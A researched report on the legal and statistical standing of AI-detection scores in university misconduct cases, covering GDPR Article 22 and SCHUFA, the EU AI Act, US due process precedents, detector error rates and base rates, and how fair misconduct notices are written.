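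### Article 22 and SCHUFA in the EU

Article 22 of the EU's GDPR is stricter. It bars decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Consent is a weak basis for a university because a student who fears failing the course if they refuse has not consented freely.

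In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German company that produces credit scores, the Court of Justice considered how much human involvement is enough. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied a negative score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but it gave her only general information and treated the details as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision.

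The Court of Justice disagreed, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case. The Court of Justice was also concerned that if only the bank made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank would not know enough to do so.

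Many lecturers, like the bank in *SCHUFA*, receive a percentage score from a company and cannot say how the company produced it. If a university nearly always penalises students above a certain score, a student could use *SCHUFA* to argue that the score is the real decision, even if a person formally signs it off.

The comparison is imperfect. SCHUFA made credit scores for outside banks, whereas a detector company usually processes essays on the university's behalf, so the university is responsible for both the score and the penalty. The ruling also concerned contracts rather than exam regulations. A university that often clears students with high detector scores would also have a good defence, because it could show that its staff do not simply follow the software.

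In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. If the company claimed a trade secret, it had to give the information to the regulator or court, which would weigh the two sides' interests. The same rules could apply to a detector company that refuses to explain its scores, if the decision falls under Article 22.

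### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk, and its Annex III lists high-risk uses. In education, these are deciding admissions or assigning people to institutions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education someone should receive, and "monitoring and detecting prohibited behaviour of students during tests". An essay-scoring engine would normally count as evaluating learning outcomes, and exam-monitoring software as detecting prohibited behaviour. A system can be exempt from the high-risk category if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk, but not if it profiles people.

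Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than its reliability warrants. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The organisation must also tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

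These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, came into force on 27 July. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it postponed the obligations for systems listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market may have longer. Under the Act's original transitional rule, they came under these duties only if their design changed significantly, and suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities had until August 2030 to comply. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) still lists a separate deadline for public authorities.

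Article 86, the right to an explanation, lets someone who has been significantly and adversely affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* both describe the postponement as covering Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, which include Articles 14 and 26. On that reading, Article 86 was not postponed, because it is in Chapter IX, and it has applied since 2 August 2026.

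A student might still struggle to use Article 86 before December 2027, because it covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, the rule that makes the uses in Annex III high-risk, has been postponed. A university could argue that no system is legally high-risk until that rule applies. The student could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that lawmakers could easily have postponed Article 86 too if they had wanted to. The student's reading fits the dates better, but the university's is defensible. Even if the student wins, Article 86 gives them a right only to an explanation and does not oblige anyone to reconsider the decision.

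A ban in force since February 2025 prohibits schools and universities from using AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Exam software that claimed to detect a guilty expression would already be illegal, whatever happens in 2027.

### Is coursework a test?

A detector that checks an essay written at home over three weeks probably does not monitor students "during tests". Coursework is not a test in ordinary English, and a detector that receives the finished essay does not monitor the student writing it. If the lawmakers had wanted to include all marked work, they could have written "assessments".

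There are two arguments for a wider reading. First, "during tests" may describe when the prohibited behaviour happened rather than when the software checked for it. A detector that checks answers typed in a timed online exam would then be high-risk, even if the lecturer ran it the next morning. A 24-hour take-home exam would be a less clear case, though the fact that the university calls it an exam supports including it. Second, according to the Act's recitals, AI in education can determine the course of a person's life, and a false finding about a dissertation can do that as easily as one about an exam.

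The second argument is weaker than it seems, because it would make almost any software used in a misconduct case a high-risk system and make the words "during tests" redundant. A student could argue instead that a detector falls under the category for evaluating learning outcomes, but a detector estimates who or what wrote the text, not what the student learned. For ordinary coursework, Article 22 of the GDPR is the better basis for a challenge, because it already applies and isn't limited to a list of educational uses.

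### Due process in the United States

The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution bars states from depriving a person of life, liberty or property without due process of law. This rule binds public schools and universities but not private ones.

*Goss v. Lopez* (1975) concerned Ohio high-school students suspended for up to ten days without a hearing. The Supreme Court held that a student facing such a suspension must receive notice of the charge and, if they deny it, an explanation of the evidence and a chance to give their side. The hearing could be an informal conversation minutes after the alleged misconduct. If a school was relying on an AI detector as evidence, the explanation would presumably have to mention it.

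Before deciding how much process is due, a court asks whether the student has lost anything the Constitution protects. A suspension from a public school qualifies. For university students, the Supreme Court has more than once assumed a protected interest without deciding whether one exists, and a zero on one essay may not be enough. If there is a protected interest, courts apply *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) and weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and how far another safeguard would reduce it, and the burden on the government. This test is promising for a student whose essay nobody read, because reading it takes perhaps half an hour and could prevent an obvious mistake.

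The courts require less process for academic decisions than for disciplinary ones. In *Board of Curators v. Horowitz* (1978), a public medical school had dismissed a student for poor clinical work. The Supreme Court held that she was not entitled to a hearing, because judging her performance required expert evaluation. An accusation of cheating looks more like discipline, since it concerns the student's conduct. But a university that gives the student a zero may argue that the grade was an academic decision.

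Even then, deference has a limit. In *Regents of the University of Michigan v. Ewing* (1985), the Supreme Court said judges should not override a genuinely academic decision unless it departed so far from accepted norms as to show that the decision-maker "did not actually exercise professional judgment". Ewing lost because the faculty had considered his whole academic record. A lecturer who merely copied an AI-generated score would have much weaker evidence of having exercised professional judgment.

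Private institutions generally have to follow the rules they publish. In *Tedeschi v. Wagner College* (1980), New York's highest court held that a private college had to substantially follow its own procedure for suspending students, which included a hearing that the student had not received. Courts in many states treat the student handbook as part of a contract, although they rarely enforce every detail. In disputes over AI, Newby sued Adelphi, a private university, and Haishan Yang, a doctoral student expelled over alleged AI use in an exam, sued the University of Minnesota, a public one.

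The closest American law to European data protection is the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act. It lets students at federally funded institutions, or the parents of younger pupils, inspect education records and ask for inaccurate ones to be corrected. A student could use it to ask a university to fix an 85 recorded as a 58, but not to dispute whether they deserved the grade they were given.

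### A lecturer who never read the essay

Suppose a lecturer sees an AI-detection score of 84%, gives the essay a zero without opening it, and the university records the mark.

In the UK, the zero is a decision, and probably a significant one if the essay counts towards the student's degree. The lecturer could have ignored the score but did not consider whether it was right, like the manager who glanced at the candidates marked red. The university would therefore have to provide the Article 22C safeguards. Skimming the first page before entering the zero would probably not change this, because the lecturer would have to assess the essay and the score together and know enough about the detector to question its score.

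The answer is different if the lecturer enters no mark and sends the case to a misconduct panel. The flag then only starts an inquiry, and the panel decides. If its members read the essay, hear the student and are willing to reject the score, a person was meaningfully involved and Article 22C does not apply. If they hear the student but uphold every score above 80%, their involvement may not be meaningful, and Article 22C may still apply.

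In the EU, the lecturer's mark of zero would be unlawful unless one of the exceptions applied, and *SCHUFA* would make it harder for the university to argue that a human made the decision because the lecturer signed it. The AI Act would probably not help the student, since the work was coursework.

At an American public university, the student would first have to show that the zero deprived them of something the Constitution protects, such as their place on the course. They could then argue that they had no chance to respond, and quote *Ewing* if the university called the decision academic. At a private university, the student's case would depend almost entirely on the handbook. If it requires instructors to review the work themselves, the lecturer broke the rules, but if it lets them grade at their discretion, the student may have no legal claim.

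In any of these places, the student has to find out whether the lecturer opened the essay. The ICO recommends that organisations record how a person was involved in each decision, so a British student should ask for that record and any emails about the essay. An email that mentions only the percentage would be useful evidence, as would a file log showing nobody opened the essay before the lecturer entered the zero.

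## What an AI-detection score can prove

A high score from a good detector is evidence that a language model produced much of an essay's wording. It cannot show how the student used the model or whether the rules allowed it. The strength of the evidence depends on the detector's error rates, the kind of writing, and how common AI-written essays are among those the university checks. Lecturers usually don't know any of these when they see a score.

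### How detectors work

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, so its prose tends to be more predictable than a person's. The simplest detectors measure this predictability by running the essay through a language model and recording the probability it assigns to each word, given the words before it. These probabilities combine into a figure called perplexity, which is high when the words are hard to predict. If the model gave every word a one-in-20 chance, the perplexity would be 20. Some detectors also measure burstiness, which *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) describes as the variation in sentence length and structure. AI-generated text tends to score low on both.

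Other detectors use a classifier trained to tell human text from AI-generated text by learning from examples of each. The University of Melbourne's *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool* explains that Turnitin trained its detector on AI-generated text and roughly two decades of academic writing from its own archive. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) points out that a classifier may learn signs of writing style along with signs of who or what wrote the text. If most of the human examples were clumsy and most of the AI examples were polished, the detector could flag a student's writing because it is polished.

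Colorado State University's *Why you can’t find Turnitin’s AI Writing Detection tool* notes that a lecturer cannot click through from an AI-detection report to a matching source. This is because a language model generates new text. The highlighted passages come from the same detector as the percentage score, though they may look like the matches in a plagiarism report, so comparing them with the score does not independently check the result.

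### What Turnitin's percentage means

Turnitin's percentage is the share of qualifying prose that its detector classes as likely AI-generated, not the probability that the student cheated. The share includes AI text that someone may then have run through a paraphraser or a "bypasser", a tool for disguising AI writing. If a 3,000-word report contains 1,000 words of prose and the rest is tables and bullet points, a score of 60% refers to about 600 words, or a fifth of the report.

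A score also depends on the version of the detector. Turnitin added detection of disguised AI text in August 2025, and the University of Bristol's *Turnitin AI detection update* (2025) told staff that they would have to resubmit older work to use it. The same essay could therefore get different scores before and after the update.

Melbourne reports accuracy figures from an August 2023 white paper by Turnitin, which counted a document as AI-written if it scored above 20%. Turnitin flagged 84.2% of about 7,000 documents that mixed human and AI writing, and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 800,000 student papers submitted before 2019. These are the company's own figures and are three years old. They also group together all scores above 20%, so they do not show how much stronger a score of 84% is than one of 25% as evidence of AI use.

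### How many flags are false

A false positive rate of 1% means that the detector flags one in every 100 human-written essays. The share of flagged essays that are human-written is a different figure, which also depends on the detection rate (the share of AI-written essays that the detector flags) and the prevalence (the share of all essays that are AI-written).

Call the prevalence p, the detection rate d and the false positive rate f. Correct flags make up d × p of all the essays, and false flags make up f × (1 − p). The share of flags that are false is therefore:

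f(1 − p) / (dp + f(1 − p))

If a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate checks 10,000 essays, of which 1,000 are AI-written, it correctly flags 900 and wrongly flags 90 of the other 9,000. About 9% of its flags are therefore false. If only 200 of the essays are AI-written, the same detector correctly flags 180 and wrongly flags 98, so about 35% of its flags are false. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with Turnitin's figures from 2023.

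| AI-written essays in 10,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false | Same share with Turnitin's 2023 figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (2%) | 180 | 98 | 35% | 29% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 900 | 90 | 9% | 7% |
| 3,000 (30%) | 2,700 | 70 | 3% | 2% |

Nobody knows how many student submissions are written by AI. Turnitin (2026) announced that about 15% of essay submissions since October 2025 had more than 80% AI-generated writing, up from an average of 3% when it launched the detector in 2023. An article republished by the University of Technology Sydney gives Turnitin's figure for Australian universities and colleges as 10%, with some AI use in 53.6% of submissions. These counts come from the detector, so they include its false flags and leave out any AI text it missed. If the true share has risen to 10% or more, a flag is stronger evidence than it was in 2023, but honest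 students would still face almost as many false flags.

A panel should also consider how common AI-written text is in the kind of work it is judging. It is presumably rarer in essays typed in a supervised room than in essays written at home. If a lecturer runs the detector only on essays that already look suspicious, AI-written text is probably more common among those essays than in the whole class.

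In both worked examples, a flagged essay is more likely than not to be AI-written, so a panel applying the balance of probability might find against a student on the score alone. If 2% of essays were AI-written, a university that did this would punish 98 honest students along with 180 who had submitted AI-written work.

The calculation also assumes that the panel knows nothing else about the flagged student. At 10% prevalence, the odds that an essay is AI-written are 1 to 9 before the check and 10 to 1 after a flag. If the student then produces drafts of a kind that honest students are ten times as likely to have, the odds fall to even. The "ten times" is invented, and no panel could measure the real figure precisely, but the example shows how far ordinary evidence can lower the odds after a flag.

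### Forty honest essays

If an AI detector has a 1% false positive rate, a student who writes 40 essays without AI has about a 33% chance of being falsely flagged at least once (1 − 0.99^40). This assumes that the errors are independent, so a flag on one essay doesn't make a flag on the next more likely.

False flags on the same student's essays may not be independent, because a student whose style triggers the detector once will probably write in a similar style again. In the extreme case, over 40 essays each, 1% of honest students would get 40 false flags and the rest would get none, though the average would still be 0.4 per student.

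A student is more likely to be wrongly flagged at least once when a detector checks several of their essays. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, studied 7,462 applications to an American master's programme, each with about five essays. They ran two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on the essays from 2020 to 2022, which applicants almost certainly wrote without ChatGPT. In 2022, Pangram labelled 2.8% of essays as AI-written or partly AI-written, and 11.9% of applicants had at least one such essay. If the errors had been independent, about 13% of applicants would have been affected, so the errors were only slightly concentrated among the same applicants. This pattern may not hold for 40 essays written over a whole degree.

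If errors cluster, a second flag from the same detector adds less evidence than the first. The student with autism whose complaint the OIA upheld had two essays flagged, and the provider eventually cleared the student both times.

### What recent tests found

The newer commercial detectors make few mistakes on ordinary human writing. Isley and colleagues found that, on the essays written before ChatGPT, GPTZero's high-confidence "AI written" label was wrong for 0.1% to 0.3% of each year's essays. Pangram's equivalent label was wrong for at most 0.1%. When "mixed" labels also counted as flags, at any level of confidence, the rates rose to 1% to 1.6% for GPTZero and 1.4% to 2.8% for Pangram. A lecturer who accuses students over a "mixed" label is therefore using a much less reliable test than one who waits for "AI written", even with the same software.

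In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), GPTZero and Pangram did even better, making no errors on 200 human-written texts and catching all the AI-generated texts, which came from recent models. No errors in 200 texts is still consistent with an actual false positive rate of up to about 1.5%. The human-written texts included research abstracts, Wikipedia pages, Reddit posts and news articles, but no student essays.

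Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues at the University of Notre Dame tested two detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on 642 published abstracts in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026). Neither flagged any of the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015. When an AI model wrote new abstracts from the articles, Pangram missed fewer than 3% of them and GPTZero about 15%.

The original abstracts from 2023 to 2025 are harder to interpret, because some researchers may have used AI. Pangram flagged 14.9% of them overall, with rates of 26.6% in theology and 2.1% in chemistry. Karr and colleagues take this as a sign that detectors behave unevenly across subjects. But Pangram flagged none of the 74 older theology abstracts, so theologians may have started using AI more than chemists did.

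Publicly available research detectors vary far more. Park and colleagues ran 13 of them, with their default settings, on manuscripts that non-native English speakers had sent to a professional editing company, where one of the three authors works. On manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, the false positive rates ranged from 0.0% to 100%. A detector that flags every human text can't distinguish human writing from AI writing, so a university relying on a free detector should first find out which one it is.

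None of these tests included Turnitin. The University of Waterloo's *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* says that Turnitin flagged human writing as 100% AI-generated more than once in the university's tests. That proves such errors happen, but the page does not say how many texts the university tested, so readers cannot calculate an error rate from it.

### Non-native English speakers and autistic writers

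The best-known evidence of bias is a 2023 study in which Stanford University researchers tested seven detectors on English-test essays by non-native speakers. The detectors misclassified over 61% of these essays but were almost perfect on essays by native speakers, according to Aformeziem in *Catching the wrong students*. One detector flagged nearly 98% of the non-native speakers' essays, according to the review *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025).

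Low perplexity was the likely cause. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes how the Stanford researchers tested this. They asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the non-native speakers' essays sound more like a native speaker's, and the detectors misclassified far fewer of them. When they had ChatGPT simplify the vocabulary in American schoolchildren's essays, the detectors misclassified more.

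Later tests do not show the same bias in newer commercial detectors. Isley and colleagues found no evidence that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants, or applicants who had taken an English test, more often than others. However, GPTZero wrongly flagged only about 0.8% of people who applied before ChatGPT was released, so there were few errors to compare. People applying to a competitive master's programme may also write better English than many students whom universities accuse of using AI.

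Park and colleagues compared the manuscripts before and after native-speaking editors corrected them. Editing reduced one detector's false positive rate from 16.7% to 7.6% but raised another's from 25.2% to 31.6%. The study included no manuscripts by native speakers, so it could not directly measure bias against non-native writers.

A student who cites the 2023 study against a current detector relies on old evidence about different software. But a university that dismisses the concern needs evidence about its own detector. A low overall error rate is not enough, because the errors could still mainly affect one group.

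Even less is known about autistic writers. Chambers and Kelley ran a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 on nearly 60,000 Reddit posts. It flagged 1.9% of posts from autism forums and 1.5% from general ones. When the researchers cut longer posts to exactly 300 words, the figures were 1.7% and 1.2%. They could not confirm which posters were autistic, and the detector is obsolete, so the result is a reason to test current detectors but does not prove that they are biased.

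### Edited and disguised text

Many disputed essays probably mix human and AI writing. Karr and colleagues asked an AI model to improve the prose of each original abstract and make it sound more human. Pangram flagged 64% of the rewritten older abstracts and 80% of the newer ones, and GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. The researchers present this as a stand-in for editing that university guidelines allow, but their instructions did not limit the model to correcting grammar. The test shows what may happen when students have AI rewrite their own paragraphs, not when they accept a few spelling corrections.

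What counts as cheating depends on the assignment. Curtin University's *Update on Turnitin AI-Detection Tool* (2025) recommends that students use the university's version of Grammarly, a writing assistant. If an assignment allows AI editing, a detector can correctly flag the work of a student who has done nothing wrong.

Students who had permission to use AI add to the number of innocent students among those flagged. In the example with 10% prevalence, suppose that 100 of the 1,000 students with AI-written essays had permission. At a 90% detection rate, the detector would flag 90 of them. With the 90 false flags, 180 of the 990 flagged students would be innocent, or 18% instead of 9%.

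Text that alternates between human and AI sentences is even harder to classify. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* cites research showing that detectors do poorly when the segments are short or a person has edited the AI's sentences. Highlighting on a single sentence is therefore weak evidence that AI wrote it. University of Melbourne guidance tells staff to consider the whole piece of writing instead of relying on sentence-by-sentence results.

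Students can buy a "humaniser", software that rewrites AI text to get past detectors. After Karr and colleagues ran their AI-written abstracts through one, Pangram and GPTZero flagged no more than about 4% of them. *Evaluating the Performance of AI Text Detectors, Few-Shot and Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) used only 49 samples and found that GPTZero's detection rate fell from 94% to 82% after ordinary paraphrasing and to 52% after humanising. Neither result shows whether Turnitin's August 2025 update works any better.

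Humanisers also make the remaining flags less trustworthy. If they cut the detection rate in the 10% example from 90% to 50%, the detector would correctly flag 500 essays instead of 900 but still wrongly flag 90, so the share of flags that are wrong would rise from 9% to 15%.

### When detectors disagree

Detectors often disagree, so a student may run a flagged essay through another one and get a clean result. On the 336 newer abstracts that AI had rewritten, Pangram flagged 80% and GPTZero 49%, so they disagreed on at least 30% of them.

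A clean result from a second detector helps the student more if that detector rarely misses AI text. With a 1% false positive rate, a clean result divides the odds that the essay is AI-written by about ten if the detector catches 90% of AI text, but only by about two if it catches half. These figures assume that the two detectors make mistakes independently, but both could be prone to flagging the same formulaic prose. For the same reason, a second flag is not fully separate proof.

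A student or lecturer who tries five detectors and reports only the most convenient result has shown very little. A panel should ask which detectors and versions they used, and see all the results.

### Keep the detector or switch it off

The University of Melbourne uses Turnitin's detector to screen students' work. Staff may look further when a score is high, but they need other evidence before making an allegation. The university argues that much of the criticism of detectors concerns poor free tools or wrongly assumes that a high score automatically leads to a finding of misconduct. The University of Wisconsin–Superior also offers Turnitin's detector, but its Canvas guide warns staff that getting a score does not make the result valid.

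Waterloo switched the detector off in September 2025, citing on its page unreliability, bias against students whose first language is not English, and the cost in US dollars. Curtin disabled it on all campuses from 1 January 2026 but kept the text-matching tool. Curtin's page mentions trust and clarity but not error rates. In South Africa, the University of Cape Town announced that it would stop using AI detectors from 1 October 2025 (Nozulela, 2025, *UCT discontinues AI detection tools, including Turnitin’s AI Score*). Nova News' *UFS to stop AI detection software across all faculties* reports a similar decision by the University of the Free State, from July.

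Waterloo also says that no product can effectively identify AI-generated text. The 2026 tests of GPTZero and Pangram contradict this for unedited text, but the claim is close to true for text run through a humaniser.

Lecturers can still suspect students of using AI without a detector, and their judgments may be less accurate than the software's. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge up to 100 essays each, half of them AI-generated according to GPTZero. Of the essays the officers thought were probably AI-generated, GPTZero classified about a third as human-written. In a class where only one essay in ten was AI-written, officers with the same error rates would have been wrong about most of the essays they suspected. A lecturer who knows a student's earlier work might do better than an admissions officer reading a stranger's essay.

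The case for switching detectors off rests more on how universities use the scores. Teleki, Choi and colleagues audited the public AI policies of 79 American universities in *The Due Process Deficit*. They found that most published no guidance on how staff reach a misconduct decision after a detector flags a student, whether a person has to review it, or what the student can do about it. Melbourne's rule against relying on the score alone protects students only if staff know it and follow it.

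A university that wants to keep its detector could at least measure the false positive rate on its own students' work. It could run the software on essays from before ChatGPT, as Isley and colleagues did, and compare the results across subjects and between native and non-native speakers. It would need to check data protection rules before uploading old essays to an outside company. If it cannot run this test or get equivalent figures from the supplier, it has no good basis for telling a panel how much weight to give a flag.

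## Screening, notice and disclosure after a flag

A lecturer who receives a flag can close the matter, talk to the student or make an allegation. To choose sensibly, the lecturer needs to check what AI use the assignment allowed and then read the essay. Either check can end the case before the student has to respond.

### Checking the rule and reading the essay

Checking the rule first makes sense because it takes less time. The University of Sydney's *Academic integrity* page says students may use AI in unsupervised assessments as long as they acknowledge it, and that each unit outline shows whether an assessment allows AI. A high score on an essay with a proper acknowledgement would give a Sydney lecturer no reason to accuse the student. UTS's *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* (2026) makes the same point about disclosed use.

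Other universities are stricter. Under the University of Oxford's *Student Disciplinary Procedure (Academic Cases)* (2026), students who use AI without authorisation to prepare assessed work commit misconduct even if they then rewrite the output. Oxford's examples of AI tools include translation and paraphrasing software. Australian Catholic University allowed students to use Grammarly in 2024 but told them to switch off the function that generates and rewrites text, so a student could break the rules by leaving that function on.

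The lecturer then reads the essay to see whether anything besides the detector's result supports the suspicion. Under ACU's *Student Academic Misconduct Procedure*, the academic in charge of the unit has five working days to review the work, any software report and the assessment requirements, and can ask the student for informal clarification. The academic then drops the matter, treats it as possible poor academic practice or refers it for investigation. An academic integrity officer considers the evidence again before the university formally notifies the student.

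Some reasons for suspecting AI use are much better than others. ACU's *Identifying AI use in misconduct cases* lists invented references and quotations, which a lecturer can check against the sources. ACU's *General Academic Integrity matters*, another page for staff, adds correct grammar, bland expression and fewer typing errors, but a careful student using a spellchecker may produce writing with the same features. Detectors also tend to flag predictable prose, so a lecturer who cites bland expression alongside a high detector score may be counting the same evidence twice.

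Oxford makes it hard to refer a case without reading the work. The chair of examiners has to send the Proctors' Office the Turnitin report, an analysis of the problem, the assignment instructions and a copy of the work with the main passages of concern marked. The office returns incomplete reports. A caseworker then makes preliminary enquiries and can send the work back for normal marking.

If staff close the matter, they still have to decide whether to tell the student. The OIA's *Academic disciplinary procedures* recommends doing so, whereas ACU's procedure mentions telling only the staff concerned. Saying nothing spares the student some worry, but a student who knows that a detector once wrongly flagged their writing can cite that error if they are flagged again, as the autistic student in OIA case CS072501 did.

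### What the notice should contain

The OIA expects providers to tell students in writing, at the start of the process, which offence they are suspected of and why. Students should also receive the available evidence and have a reasonable opportunity to respond before anyone decides the case. The OIA published this guidance in *The good practice framework* (2018), four years before ChatGPT, and its passages on detection software are about text matching. The OIA's July 2025 casework note applies the same principles to AI.

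A notice that alleges only "academic misconduct" is too vague. If it does not quote the assignment's rule on AI, a student who used a grammar checker cannot tell whether the university is accusing them of that or of having a chatbot write the essay.

The OIA advises providers to consider whether they suspect the whole submission or only part of it, and to explain what made them suspicious. The detector's highlighting may cover most of an essay, so the lecturer should mark the specific passages they suspect.

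Staff should share both the software report and their own analysis of it. If a lecturer thinks the essay doesn't match the student's other work, the OIA expects examples from that work.

The student should receive all the relevant evidence, including the detector's report. If staff rely on a file's metadata, such as its editing time, they should explain what they think it shows so that the student can respond. For example, the editing time may be short because the student wrote the essay in another program and pasted it in at the end.

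The OIA's *Academic misconduct tips for providers* recommend telling students if a penalty would stop them from taking up a placement, moving to the next year or graduating. Repeating a year can also mean more fees and rent. A student who thinks the worst outcome is a lower mark may not bother to see an adviser.

The notice should include contact details for an independent adviser, such as one at the students' union. Disabled students may need more time to reply or a different kind of meeting. *Students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct* (White and Curtis, 2026) recommends making counselling services better known, especially to international students, who are less likely to seek psychological support.

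ACU allows students 10 working days to reply in writing. The OIA gives no fixed period, but students should have long enough to read the evidence, find any notes and speak to an adviser. The period should therefore start when the student receives the evidence, even if the university sent the allegation earlier.

Some universities disclose the evidence even for a preliminary review. *Academic Integrity Matters*, a guide from the student association ANUSA, says the Australian National University's notice of an initial review should contain both the allegation and the evidence. Oxford's first letter may contain only a summary of the report, which might be enough to tell a student that a case exists but not enough for them to answer a claim about specific paragraphs.

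### Two notices for the same essay

Suppose a second-year student submits a history essay on Britain's General Strike of 1926. The assignment allows AI for checking spelling and grammar but not for drafting. Turnitin's detector gives the essay a score of 62%, and the lecturer cannot find two of its quotations on the pages the student cited. A defective notice might read:

> Turnitin has detected AI-generated content in your essay. This is a serious breach of academic integrity. You must attend a meeting on Thursday and bring proof that you wrote the work yourself.

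A sound notice for the same essay might read:

> I am concerned that you may have used AI to draft part of your essay on the General Strike. Nobody has decided whether you did. The assignment brief, which I attach, allows you to use AI to check spelling and grammar but not to draft text. My concern is about paragraphs 4 to 7, which contain two quotations that I could not find on the pages you cite. I have marked both on the attached copy. Turnitin's AI detector also classed 62% of the essay's prose as likely AI-generated, but it can be wrong. I attach its full report. If we find no misconduct, I will mark the essay as usual. If we find misconduct, the penalty would stay on your record and could range from a reduced mark to a zero, which would mean resitting the module in August. Please reply in writing, or ask for a meeting, within 10 working days. Notes, drafts or photographs of the pages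 you quoted would help, but you do not have to prove your innocence. The students' union has independent advisers who can help you reply. Please tell me if you need more time or any other adjustment.

The defective notice presents the flag as a finding and leaves out the quotations, which are the strongest evidence and the easiest to explain. If the student had used an edition of the book with different page numbers, they could respond to the sound notice by photographing the pages and clear up the main concern the same day. With the defective notice, they would spend three days collecting proof of authorship and might arrive on Thursday without the book.

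A notice like the second one takes longer to write, which matters to a lecturer with a dozen flagged essays. But a lecturer who has only the detector's score to put in the second paragraph probably shouldn't send a notice.

### Who has to prove what

The provider has the burden of proof, so the student does not have to disprove the allegation. The OIA's *Straightforward language*, part of the 2018 framework, gives the example of a student accused of taking a phone into an exam. The provider must prove that the student had the phone.

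Students may still need to answer specific evidence. In another of the OIA's examples, a provider accuses two students of plagiarism, and one produces evidence that the other copied the work. The other student then has to rebut it. The student with the General Strike essay should likewise expect to explain the missing quotations, but has no comparable duty to explain why a detector gave the essay 62%.

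Asking for drafts does not in itself shift the burden of proof, and the OIA encourages providers to ask. Staff shift it when they treat a student's failure to produce drafts as proof of cheating, since plenty of people write over their old versions. (What drafts can prove is a separate question.)

A strict burden of proof on the university will let some students who cheated go unpunished, because the student holds nearly all the evidence about how they wrote the essay. But an honest student who threw away their notes cannot recover them, while the university can design future assignments so that authorship is easier to check.

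### The essays the student never saw

In case CS072501, the provider had not shown the autistic student all the material the panel used to compare the essay with the student's other work. The student could not attend the hearing, so they depended on their written response. They could describe how they had planned the essay, but they had no fair opportunity to explain why it differed from work they did not know the panel was using.

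Such a difference can have innocent causes. For example, a student may have had more time for one essay or known more about its subject. The OIA's casework note therefore advises providers to say which earlier pieces they are considering, so that the student can comment on whether and how their approach changed.

The panel also gave inadequate reasons for both its finding and the penalty, which the OIA criticised. Without adequate reasons, a student preparing an appeal has to guess which evidence the panel rejected.

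The provider cleared the student on reconsideration. The OIA recommended that the provider review its rules so that AI offences appear in its core policy, and that its formal notifications specify which offence it suspects and why.

The case is good evidence that disclosure and reasons matter. The OIA made no finding on the student's argument that the detector was biased against their writing. In its casework note, however, the OIA asks providers to consider whether their assumptions about AI use could be biased against the writing style of disabled students or students whose first language is not English.

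Complaints rarely succeed as fully as this one did. According to the OIA's *Annual Report 2025*, it found only 2% of the complaints it closed that year fully Justified, and 61% of academic discipline complaints were Not Justified. The faults in this case are more common. When the OIA published its casework note, it said that dissatisfied students had often not received a full explanation of why the provider thought they had misused AI, or a fair opportunity to respond to the evidence.

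### Australian Catholic University in 2024

ACU registered nearly 6,000 cases of alleged academic misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI, according to internal documents seen by the ABC. Tania Broadley, the deputy vice-chancellor, told Bergin that these figures were "substantially overstated". She said the university dismissed a quarter of referrals, and that about half of the confirmed breaches involved unauthorised or undisclosed AI use. She would not say how many students the university had wrongly accused.

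The 6,000 figure in the documents counts cases rather than students, and includes some cases that had nothing to do with AI. A summary above the republished article misreports this, saying the university used AI to accuse about 6,000 students. The figure also doesn't show how many accusations were false. The dismissed quarter is an imperfect guide to that, because a university can dismiss a case for lack of evidence against a student who did cheat, or uphold one against a student who didn't.

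The two sets of figures are also hard to reconcile. If 90% of 6,000 referrals concerned AI, about 600 did not. If cases stayed in the same category, at most about 600 confirmed breaches did not involve AI. Those made up half of all confirmed breaches, so there were no more than about 1,200 confirmed breaches. Adding the 1,500 or so dismissed referrals still leaves at least 3,300 referrals, more than half, unexplained.

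Many of those may have ended as "poor academic practice", which ACU does not count as a breach. Others may have changed category or remained open. The ABC's figures may also be too high, as Broadley said, but Bergin's article gives no alternative total from the university.

The ABC saw emails in which academic integrity officers at ACU asked students for handwritten and typed notes and their internet search histories, to rule out AI use. A search history can reveal a student's health problems or religion, and it would not show AI use on another device. One student said that staff had no search warrant, but that students facing the cost of repeating a unit "just do what they want". Broadley said the university no longer made such requests.

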